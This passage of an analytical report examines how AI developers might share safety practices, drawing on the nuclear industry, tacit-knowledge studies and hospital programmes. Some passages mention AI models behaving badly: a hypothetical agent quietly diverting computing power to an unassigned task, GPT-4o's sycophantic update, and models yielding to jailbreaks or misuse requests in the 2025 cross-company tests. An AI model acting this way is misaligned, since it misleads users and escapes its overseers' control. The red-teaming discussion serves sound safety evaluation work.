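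The agencies can use guidance to tell companies what they intend to do, but it does not bind the courts, and private plaintiffs can sue without the agencies' permission, as the subscribers did. An exemption would protect companies from both agency enforcement and private lawsuits. But guidance might be enough for exchanges that are probably legal already, since it would give company lawyers something to rely on. The CEI, a free-market think tank, and Brookings, a centrist one, both want the agencies to clarify the rules, which suggests that the demand doesn't come only from developers' lobbying.

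### Why a developer might share anyway

Developers do publish safety research, often to their own disadvantage, and the most obvious reason is reputation. Good papers persuade governments and customers that a company is competent, and they attract researchers, who like to be able to show their work. But a company can improve its reputation by showing that it has a method, without helping anyone else use it. A paper that reports an impressive result and leaves out the tedious details may do more for the company's reputation than a thorough manual would.

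Customers create a similar pressure with a similar gap, since their demands probably won't do much about risks they never encounter. A bank that buys access to a model wants evidence that it won't leak account details or follow instructions hidden in an email, and it can ask every supplier for the same tests. The bank has much less reason to pay to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, because it would bear only a tiny share of the harm and every developer's customers would benefit. Some problems would alarm both the bank and catastrophe researchers, such as an agent that quietly diverts computing power to a task nobody gave it.

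A stronger motive for sharing is that one company's accident can hurt the others. If any developer's model helped someone attack a power grid, governments might restrict all developers, and the public might not distinguish between them. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) adds that cooperation can strengthen this motive, because companies that work together come to depend on each other's commitment to safety.

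Whether an accident at one company also harms its rivals depends on the accident. In October 2023 a self-driving car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a street in San Francisco. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Cruise's main rival, Waymo, kept operating and expanded. The risk of being harmed by a competitor's accident gives a company good reason to help prevent one that would discredit the whole industry, but not one that would only remove the competitor.

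Companies may also match each other's safety policies without any agreement. Anthropic has long argued that a developer can start a "race to the top" by adopting a demanding policy, because rivals then look careless until they adopt one too. The order of events fits this argument. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. But the British government asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and companies jointly pledged to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024, so the later frameworks might have appeared without Anthropic's example.

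Matching is also limited as a way to spread safety practices because a rival sees only the policy and not the work behind it. Competitive pressure can also lower standards, since a company that sees a rival release a model with weaker safeguards may decide it can relax its own. The race to the top is therefore decent evidence that rivals respond to each other's public commitments, but it does little to show that their daily work improves as a result.

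### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit through which competitors could cooperate on safety. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about model weaknesses, threats, and worrying new capabilities.

Companies can avoid some of the obstacles to direct exchange by using an intermediary. It can remove company names from a report before passing it on, which reduces embarrassment and antitrust risk, and it can keep attack details away from the public. Each company also doesn't have to negotiate separately with five others. Companies could use the intermediary to share safety practices they would never publish.

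It is hard to judge whether they do so because very few details of the arrangement are public, as Felstead notes in the longer paper. One reported use is detecting "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider collects a model's answers to build an imitation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the Forum for this purpose. The companies were still unsure what they could lawfully share.

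Detecting distillation has some value for safety, because a model copied this way may lack the original's safeguards. It also protects the members' revenue from competitors outside the group, and no member gives up an advantage over another by taking part. The example shows that rivals can exchange sensitive information quickly when their commercial interests coincide, but it is weak evidence that one of them would tell the others how it caught its own model misbehaving.

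### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a more ambitious body, an American organisation funded mostly by industry that would test the most powerful AI systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Later that month the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on such a body.

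Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to set up a standards body without the government, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information broke the story on 24 September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan who hoped for a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

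According to Stan, the authority would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has explained how it would enforce the standards. The latest detailed reports date from late September, and by early December 2026 there was no sign that the authority had opened.

It is also uncertain which companies would join the proposed standards body. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly advised President Trump against it (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that he agreed AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them.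 His complaint has some force even if the founders are sincere, because a rule that every new model must pass months of expensive tests would burden Cohere far more than Google. But if the rule were voluntary, the least careful developers could ignore it.

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation would not be enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised the industry's attempts to police itself. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues instead that independent standard-setting and auditing would be better than a regulator under the White House's control. That argument depends on independence, and a body that its three largest members founded and will probably fund would have to show that it is independent.

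The plan is weaker than the comparison with FINRA suggests. A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA by law. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. That supervision has also helped to protect self-regulators in finance from antitrust claims. The AI companies would have none of this. They would set standards among themselves with less protection from antitrust claims than brokers have and no obvious way to punish a member that leaves.

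The government may act before the plan is carried out. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The deadline follows a voluntary accord that the president and several AI executives signed in September. Three bills before Congress would go further by giving a new regulator the power to block dangerous models. If auditors start work before anyone has agreed what they should check, the authority could still be a useful place to settle that.

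### What the nuclear industry had

The American nuclear industry created the best-known institution of this kind after an accident that shared knowledge might have prevented. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made much the same mistake, without serious damage. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors recognised the danger, but their warning never reached the control room at Three Mile Island because nobody had made sure it was passed on, not because a rival had kept it secret.

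The operating companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of that year, and all of them joined. INPO collects incident reports and sends warnings to every plant, but it works mainly through visits. A team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other plants spends about two weeks at a site, watching people work and reading their procedures, and then gives the plant a confidential grade. These visits suit the transfer of safety practices unusually well, because the visiting engineers can point out weaknesses that don't show up in the plant's own documents, and they go home having seen how another plant does the job.

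Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the nuclear industry's belief that an accident at one plant could close them all. The belief had a basis in law as well as public opinion. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident's damages exceed the plant's own insurance, the owners of every other large reactor have to contribute. AI developers share a reputation to some extent, but no statute makes one developer pay for another's accident.

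The utilities also had little to lose by helping each other. In 1979 most of them were regional monopolies, so a company in Georgia could teach one in Illinois to run its reactor better without losing customers. AI developers sell to the same customers everywhere. This is probably the biggest difference between the two industries, though perhaps not one that rules out cooperation. INPO kept working after many states opened their electricity markets to competition, but by then its members had been cooperating for nearly two decades. AI companies would have to start cooperating while already competing with each other.

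INPO could also rely on the power of a regulator and an insurer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, can shut a plant, and the industry's own insurer considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The commission closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and INPO's pressure on the owner's board helped force out the company's leaders only after that. American AI developers also face some official pressure. Hashim and colleagues describe one of the three bills as in effect formalising the administration's existing approach, under which models need approval before release. But no statute yet backs that approach, and a future president could drop it.

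It is hard to tell how much INPO itself improved safety. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American plants during the 1980s and 1990s, but the commission tightened its rules in the same period and operators gained experience. INPO's plant reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily separate these effects. The secrecy probably makes operators more candid with INPO's reviewers, but it would be harder to defend in AI, where many people already suspect companies of concealing problems.

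INPO had good practices to teach, too. Its first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*, the world's first nuclear submarine, and he and other veterans brought the navy's established methods for training and checking reactor crews. No AI company has decades of such experience. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk. It offered to help developers work out new ones but said it did not want to make any of them compulsory.

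## What written methods leave out

Even when a developer publishes a careful description of a safety practice with its lawyers' approval, the recipient may be unable to carry out the practice, because some of what the developer's staff know is tacit. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, who argued that people know more than they can put into words.

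Brown and Duguid (2000), in *Knowledge and Organization*, argue that for Polanyi all knowledge has a tacit side, because nobody can use an instruction without some know-how that the instruction doesn't supply. Someone who has memorised the rules of chess, for example, still has to learn to play. Brown and Duguid say that many writers on management misread Polanyi as describing two kinds of knowledge, one that people can write down and one that they can't. If Polanyi was right, even the best guide to red-teaming is incomplete, and making it longer will only help up to a point.

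Much unwritten knowledge would be easy to write down. An engineer may never have recorded which settings a test needs, for example, but could do so in an afternoon. Better documentation will fix gaps like this, but it won't help much with know-how that is hard to put into words.

### Seven laboratories and a laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories tried to copy it. The device was cheap, and anyone who had built the simple version once could build another in a few days. It was also easy to tell whether a transfer had succeeded, because the laser either worked or didn't.

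In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the technique for building TEA lasers reached seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although there was a considerable literature and several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Four of the twelve links through which the technique spread involved someone moving for a long period. Two people described failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

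One obstacle to building the laser from a circuit diagram was the length of a wire. The diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the top electrode, but not where to put the capacitor. The capacitor was heavy, so people working from the diagram stood it on the bench, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A*. This made the lead too long, so its inductance (its opposition to rapid changes in current) was too high and the laser failed. People who had visited a working laboratory knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

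Instructions could also be too demanding. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a recipient found impossibly difficult. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

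Some laboratories held things back, typically by answering visitors' questions truthfully but volunteering nothing. But even laboratories that wanted to tell visitors everything that mattered couldn't have, because they didn't fully understand their own lasers.

Collins studied only seven laboratories, and he admitted that the case suited his argument unusually well because the technique was too new for anyone to have learned it as a student. He also noticed that published descriptions were improving, and a later article gave scale drawings, coordinates and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow that article still began by telephoning its authors, and changed the electrode material after the call.

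### Sapphire, silk thread and grease

For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University reported that sapphire crystals kept vibrating for an extraordinarily long time. Physicists express this as a quality factor, or Q, which is higher when the vibration dies away more slowly. The Moscow group measured values up to 400 million. Western laboratories that wanted sapphire mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors could not get above 100 million, and some doubted the Russian result. Collins (2001) describes in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* how a group in Glasgow finally repeated it.

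The experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating and measures how fast the vibration fades. The hard part is limiting how much energy escapes through the thread. Glasgow physicists spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced the slow fade they wanted. The Glasgow group succeeded in June 1999, after another week with Checkhov, and one of its members later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

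The Russians had published much of the method. In their book, they mentioned that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal, and they included a drawing of a very short thread. But readers could easily take the drawing as schematic, and the right amount of fat can't be put into words. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted this method and found that only some of them had suitable skin.

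Collins used the case to sort tacit knowledge into five kinds, though he put several of the examples under more than one heading.

| Kind of knowledge | Why the recipient lacks it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | The source keeps it back, or the journal has no room for it | Trial runs need only a rougher vacuum, which halves the pumping time |
| Mismatched salience | The two sides pay attention to different details | A very short thread makes the measurement easier |
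| Ostensive | Showing works better than describing | How much grease to leave on the crystal |
| Unrecognised | The source doesn't know that it matters | The choice of thread and clamp, before anyone understood its effect |
| Uncognised | People can do it without knowing how | None in this case, but speaking grammatically is a familiar one |

Concealed knowledge could be written down, but nobody has bothered, or wanted, to do it. Mismatched and unrecognised knowledge can also be written down, but only after somebody notices it, which people in Glasgow did by watching each other work. Written descriptions will always convey ostensive and uncognised knowledge poorly.

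The Glasgow group thought it had mainly learned patience. Its members used to accept a reading once several runs agreed, but Checkhov went on making tiny adjustments for days. The visits also persuaded them that the Russian result was real before they had seen a high reading themselves, so they kept trying. A new red team that finds nothing in its first month needs a similar reason to keep looking.

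Collins proposed that papers should report how hard a result was to get, including how many months and failed runs it took and how many runs an expert still needs. Developers could easily do this for a capability test by reporting how many approaches their staff tried before the score stopped rising. This would help recipients who can't arrange a visit, though some can manage without one. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the sapphire result using tungsten wire.

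### Whether written knowledge moves faster

Case studies can show how writing fails, but they can't measure how much it usually helps. In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities*, Zander and Kogut (1995) found that companies transferred manufacturing capabilities faster when the capabilities were more codified, meaning that documents captured more of them, and when new workers could learn them more easily.

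A companion paper from the same questionnaire, Kogut and Zander's *Knowledge of the firm and the evolutionary theory of the multinational corporation* (2003), covered 35 major Swedish innovations and 82 transfers of their manufacture to other countries. Half went to wholly owned subsidiaries and half to joint ventures, licensees and other contractors. The harder the know-how was to write down or teach, the more likely the company was to keep the transfer within its own subsidiaries. That is discouraging for AI safety practices, which usually have to pass from one company to another.

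In these data, codifiability (how well documents covered a process) also had almost no correlation with teachability (how easily a new worker could learn it). A developer that has written an excellent manual therefore shouldn't assume that its practice is easy to teach.

In the same study, how quickly competitors copied a product depended on how much of the manufacturing knowledge they already shared and how continually the innovator improved its product or process. If AI is similar, a developer that documents a practice for its customers may give little away to rivals. But factories differ from AI companies, and the study did not look at safety practices.

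### What OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models. This is the closest AI parallel to Collins's laboratories, although the companies exchanged access and results more than they taught each other a practice. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside its models to allow the tests. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared them with four of its own models.

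Claude reliably kept to an operator's instructions when a user tried to override them. It was worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests for made-up facts, Claude declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and made more errors.

Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that these two models and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse, including requests for detailed instructions for making drugs.

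Developers have since replaced all these models, so the lessons about method are now more useful than the scores. OpenAI found the tests fairly easy to run on another company's models, but wanted more shared software and standards for next time. It also valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as tests of whistleblowing. It warned against exact comparisons, partly because its staff knew their own models much better.

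One test shows the limits of what the companies could exchange. OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human red-teamers had found by working on particular OpenAI models. Claude resisted most of them, but OpenAI pointed out that Claude might have other weaknesses that these prompts didn't probe. The prompts are easy to copy, but finding the equivalent ones for Claude would have taken people who knew how to look for them.

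### Four tasks that depend on judgement

A dangerous-capability test is informative only if the testers get the model to perform as well as it can, which AI researchers call elicitation. If they do it badly, a dangerous model looks safe. A paper usually gives the tasks and the final score, and a code release adds the software around the model. Both tend to omit the failed attempts, and a recipient can't learn from either what will work on a different model. For example, in *PaperBench* (Starace and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate machine-learning papers, the testers changed their instructions to stop agents from finishing early and to make them work in small steps. The change raised the score of OpenAI's o1 from 13 to 24 per cent but lowered that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 21 to 16.

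Testers often have a second model grade answers according to written instructions. Publishing those instructions conveys what the testers meant by failure, but not which borderline cases they have learned to check by hand. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the prompt asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against families and disabled people behind professional language. Claude Sonnet 4 refused and passed. Claude Opus 4 listed lawful criteria that apply to every applicant, such as credit scores, and the automatic grader marked this as a failure. After reading many such answers, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors accounted for most of the apparent gap between Claude and their own reasoning models on that test. A recipient that ran the same code and trusted the score would have reported that gap as a real difference between the models.

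How to judge whether a red-team finding matters is even harder to write down. In another test, the operator instructed the model to speak only in poems, and the user then described a friend's possible allergic reaction. Every model dropped the verse and gave direct advice. This counted as a failure under the scoring rules, but OpenAI's staff considered it the right behaviour. They also discounted Claude's apparent success in resisting some harmful requests translated into languages such as Guaraní, because it seemed not to have understood them. A report can include such judgements and the reasons for them, but it can't list every future case in which a tester should disagree with the score.

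Noticing that training has gone wrong may depend on experience most of all. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its usual tests and trials with users had looked good, but some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company relied on the good results and released the update. A paper can describe the tests, but it can't convey what gave the testers that feeling until somebody works out how to measure it.

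In 2022, Meta released the logbook from training its OPT-175B model. It shows that when the model's errors suddenly grew, engineers restarted the run from an earlier point and lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. This kind of record is far more useful than a finished paper, but readers still have to guess which odd readings the engineers had learned to ignore.

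Nobody knows how many published safety methods leave out something essential, because few people seem to try to reproduce them. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its main claim. Only one met his standard for disclosure. These results are suggestive at most, because the study was a pilot with a single coder and new papers have had little time to be replicated.

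### How know-how travels with people

Staff who change employers are the most obvious carriers of knowledge that papers omit. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning superhuman AI, joined Anthropic in May 2024 to work on similar problems. But in an early paper, *Knowledge of the Firm, Combinative Capabilities, and the Replication of Technology*, Kogut and Zander argue that hiring new workers is not the same as changing a firm's skills, because part of the knowledge lies in how people cooperate. Collins later came to a similar view. According to Taber's (2013) review of his book on the subject, he holds that much tacit knowledge belongs to a group and not to its individual members. A red-teamer who moves to a rival may therefore still be good at finding weak points, but will no longer work with the colleagues who knew what to do about them.

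Fellowships put newcomers beside experienced researchers for months. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, pairs its fellows with mentors, some of whom work at leading developers, and Anthropic also runs a fellowship. Student placements similarly strengthened a fragile link between two laboratories in Collins's network. But the AI fellowships mainly teach research. A fellow can spend months writing a paper on deceptive models without seeing how a company decides to delay a release.

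Secondments would probably suit safety practices better. An employee on loan sees how the work is done and then returns to colleagues who can use what the employee learned, as the engineers on INPO's visiting teams do. Public examples between rival AI developers are hard to find, perhaps because the employee would also see a lot of confidential work.

A visiting red-teamer can't teach much to a deployer whose staff aren't trying to learn. *Tacit Knowledge Taxonomy and Transfer* (Dinur, 2011) studied six transfers in three multinational companies and found that no channel worked for every type of knowledge, but that all the effective ones involved a recipient that actively sought the knowledge out.

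Whether knowledge transfers also depends on what work the recipients do. Brown and Duguid noticed that some researchers describe knowledge as sticky, because it doesn't move around a company, while others describe it as leaky, because it escapes to competitors. The same idea can be both. Xerox's research centre developed the graphical user interface, with its windows and icons, but Xerox made little use of it. Apple, where researchers were working on similar things, adopted it and profited from it.

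One explanation is that people who do the same work share the know-how needed to understand each other. Knowledge therefore spreads easily within an occupation, even between competing employers, but less easily between occupations, even within one company. If this is right, a red-teamer could explain a new method more easily to a counterpart at a rival than to a product manager at their own company or a compliance officer at a bank. The bank could narrow the gap by hiring one person who has done both red-teaming and compliance work and can translate between the two.

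Brown and Duguid argue from examples and don't measure how often knowledge spreads or fails to spread. The laser also complicates their argument, because physicists in the same field couldn't learn to build it from papers. They accept that a new practice spreads slowly even among specialists until enough of them have acquired the underlying skill. Much AI safety work is new in this sense, so sharing a job title may help knowledge spread less than it does among, say, accountants.

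### Whether software escapes the problem

Lasers and crystals may seem a poor guide to AI because a program can be copied exactly at almost no cost, while a rebuilt laser can fail because a wire is too long. If a developer publishes a method without the code, an AI agent can write the code from the paper.

This objection is right about much of the work. OpenAI's tests ran on Anthropic's models without much trouble, and agents have become good at reproducing published results. In *CORE-Bench*, a benchmark from Princeton University, an agent receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce the findings. Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, declared it solved in December 2025, after Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 95 per cent of the tasks. *PaperBench* is harder because agents are not allowed to use the original code. When it appeared in April 2025, the best agent scored 21 per cent with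 the original instructions, and o1 scored 24 per cent with the revised ones. Models have improved so much since that developers should expect agents to rebuild most methods that a paper describes fully.

The same benchmarks also show that results depend on know-how. Opus 4.5 first scored only about 42 per cent on CORE-Bench. Its score rose to 78 per cent when the testers ran it inside different software, and to 95 per cent after people checked the answers by hand and corrected grading errors. Anyone could have obtained the model and the software, yet competent testers first measured less than half the true figure. PaperBench needed help from the researchers who wrote its 20 papers to decide what should count as a successful replication, because the papers did not contain all the necessary information.

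An agent that replicates a paper also has a known result to aim for, as the laser builders did, but testers of a new model don't. If the model fails a test of its ability to attack computer networks, it may lack that ability, or the testers may have elicited it badly, and they can't tell which from the score alone. This resembles what Collins calls the experimenters' regress, in which scientists who dispute what the right result is can't use the result to decide who did the experiment properly. Rebuilding the test's code faster doesn't solve this problem or settle who reads a monitor's alerts and who may stop a release.

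AI agents could eventually make red-teaming skill as easy to copy as code. Anyone who copies an agent that does red-teaming also copies its skill, including the parts nobody could put into words. The laser builders could not copy their skill this way. Petri, a free tool described on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, already uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and a hospital could run something like it without employing an experienced red-teamer. The agent would probably help most with finding ways to make the hospital's chatbot misbehave. It would help less with deciding which of those failures could hurt a patient, because that depends on how the wards use the chatbot, and the hospital's staff may never have written that down either.

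## Not knowing which parts of a practice do the work

A developer could write down everything its red team does and still not know which parts catch the problems. *Uncertain Imitability* (Lippman and Rumelt, 1982) builds a model of competition around this causal ambiguity, in which firms enter an industry one after another and cannot know in advance how efficient they will be.

Suppose that setting up a factory costs $10 million, and that one attempt in five produces a business worth $40 million while the others produce nothing. An attempt returns $8 million on average, which is less than it costs, so nobody new enters even though the successful firms keep making large profits. The model therefore explains lasting differences between firms without relying on market power or economies of scale. Klein (2012), in *Why Do Firms Differ?*, notes that the model had little impact on economists but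 became a foundation of research on business strategy.

Causal ambiguity protects a company from imitators, but it is a problem when the company wants others to copy it. *Causal Ambiguity, Complexity, and Capability-Based Advantage* distinguishes the ambiguity intrinsic to a strategy from the ambiguity a challenger perceives. A company willing to share a practice can clear up the recipient's misunderstandings, but it can't explain what it doesn't understand itself. For example, a developer's engineers can tell a hospital why their filter blocks certain drug names, but they may not know whether their chatbot gives so few dangerous answers because of the filter, because of its training, or because few of their customers ask about drugs.

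This helps explain why causal ambiguity had the second-largest weight in Szulanski's survey, where most sources had little reason to hide anything. A source that guesses wrong about which steps matter can even do harm, by insisting on a laborious step that achieves nothing and forgetting to mention an easy one that matters.

### When one choice depends on another

Rivkin (2000), in *Imitation of Complex Strategies*, asked why some successful strategies remain unmatched even though anyone can study them. His model leaves out the conventional barriers to imitation and varies only the number of elements in a strategy and how much they interact. A firm can improve the elements one by one if they don't interact. When they do, the best setting for each depends on the others, and a strategy with just 20 yes-or-no choices has more than a million combinations. Rivkin proved that finding the best combination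 is intractable, meaning that no known method can reliably do it in a reasonable time as the number of elements grows.

Imitators therefore need shortcuts, such as changing one element at a time and keeping only the changes that improve results. In Rivkin's model, firms that do this soon get stuck on a "local peak", where changing any one element makes results worse even though a better combination exists.

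The same thing could easily happen with AI safeguards. Suppose a developer sets its filter to flag anything even slightly suspicious, because it has a team that reviews flagged conversations within the hour. A bank that copies only the filter gets thousands of alerts that nobody reads. If it hires reviewers but keeps its old filter, they have almost nothing to review. Either change alone looks like a waste of money, so the bank goes back to its old setup and never learns that the two changes work well together.

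The other shortcut is to copy everything, which works only if the copy is accurate. Suppose a practice has 20 elements and the recipient gets each one right with probability 0.95, making one mistake on average. If the elements don't interact and each supplies a twentieth of the benefit, each mistake loses only that twentieth, and the copy keeps 95 per cent of the benefit on average. But if all 20 have to be right, a single mistake loses the whole benefit, and the copy works with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. Getting each element right with probability 0.99 raises this to about 82 per cent.

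Porter (1996), in *What Is Strategy?*, used similar arithmetic to argue that rivals will rarely match a whole system of activities. A rival with a 0.9 chance of matching each activity has only a 0.66 chance of matching four. He added that copying only some of the activities can leave the imitator worse off than before, citing Continental Lite, Continental Airlines' disastrous imitation of Southwest.

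Most practices probably lie between these extremes. If only five of the 20 elements are essential and nobody knows which, the copy works about 77 per cent of the time. If the source can identify the five, the recipient can copy them more carefully, and raising its accuracy on those alone to 0.99 makes the copy work about 95 per cent of the time. Identifying the essential elements can therefore help more than trying to copy everything more carefully.

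This arithmetic is too pessimistic in some ways. It assumes that mistakes are unrelated, but a team that misunderstands one element will often misunderstand several, and this clustering leaves more copies with no mistakes. It also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. People usually do if the mistake is visible, as it was for the laser builders, but a badly copied safeguard may look fine until someone attacks it.

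*Reproducing Knowledge* (Rivkin, 2001) compares an imitator with a firm that replicates its own strategy in a new place. Both find a simple strategy easy to copy and a highly intricate one equally hard, so the replicating firm has an advantage only when the strategy is moderately complex. If safety practices are similar, a source's help will be most valuable for practices of moderate complexity. Even a developer opening a second office could struggle to reproduce its most intricate practices.

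Firms that imitate the same competitor may also copy different parts of it. Balachandran and Clement (2025) argue in *When mimicry leads to divergence* that a firm finds it harder to predict what a copied component will do if the component interacts differently with the rest of its business than it does at the competitor. A bank and a hospital might therefore both follow the same developer's example and end up with few safety practices in common.

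### Bloodstream infections in Michigan and England

Theoretical models can only show how copying a practice might go wrong. Hospitals supply better evidence because they can count infections and deaths before and after adopting one.

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein to deliver drugs and fluids, but it can also let bacteria into the blood. In October 2003 hospitals in Michigan launched the Keystone project, which included a programme to prevent these bloodstream infections in intensive care. Clinicians were asked to wash their hands, use full sterile barriers, clean the patient's skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the line in the groin, and remove lines that patients no longer needed.

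Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, reported results from 103 intensive care units. The average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. A catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero in the first three months.

Besides the five instructions, the programme gave each unit a cart with all the supplies and a checklist, had staff stop colleagues who skipped a step, and gave teams regular figures on their own infections. The units also adopted a daily goals sheet and a broader safety programme at about the same time. Pronovost and colleagues did not test these parts separately. They could not randomise, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. In addition, 48 units supplied no figures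 from before the change.

The effect was probably still real. The 53 units that reported continuously from the start showed similar results, and a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend. But the evidence doesn't show which parts of the programme caused the improvement.

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) argues that the programme worked largely because it created a community of units that compared themselves with each other. Stories about harmed patients, together with figures showing that some units had far fewer infections than others, persuaded staff that they could solve the problem. Programme leaders relied mostly on persuasion, though they also had some sanctions for units that lagged behind. The paper calls the popular account, which credited the checklist, a myth and warns that it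 would lead to "cargo cult quality improvement", a reference to Richard Feynman's story about islanders who built imitation runways and waited for planes to land.

Much of this was not in the original plan. The state-wide workshops added a cocktail hour, and staff from the units gradually took over most of the agenda, telling each other about their successes and about colleagues who refused to cooperate. Two of the paper's five authors had run the programme, but they recognised how much the community mattered only by running it and then discussing it with social scientists. If a hospital had asked them at the start how to run the programme, they would have sent the protocol in good faith, but it would have left out the community, which was one of the main components.

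That explanation may be wrong, because nobody systematically observed the units while the programme was running. It was reconstructed from documents and the leaders' memories. The English attempt to repeat the programme offered a better opportunity to learn what happened, because researchers observed it as it ran.

*Matching Michigan* ran from April 2009 to March 2011 and recruited more than 200 intensive care units. The average rate in adult units fell from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.48, very close to Michigan's final figure. The units joined in four groups, so evaluators could compare those already in the programme with those still waiting. However, the waiting units were improving just as fast, and infections that patients had caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, were falling at the same rate.

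Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff for *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013). They found that England had copied most of the components but few of the features that might have made them effective.

| Feature | Michigan | England |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Procedures | Presented in a checklist that was new to the units | Nearly the same, but already government policy since 2007 |
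| Meetings | Residential workshops every six months, with all units together | Two training events for each group |
| Contact between units | Regular conference calls throughout | Conference calls dropped after poor attendance |
| Counting infections | By infection-control staff independent of the unit | By whatever method each unit chose |
| Leadership | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |

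Staff in one of the 17 units said the programme had transformed their work, and staff in five said it had strengthened existing efforts. The other 11 units changed little. Staff in only eight units understood that they should use the checklist while inserting a line, instead of filling it in later for an audit, and only two units used it that way consistently. Only three units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them.

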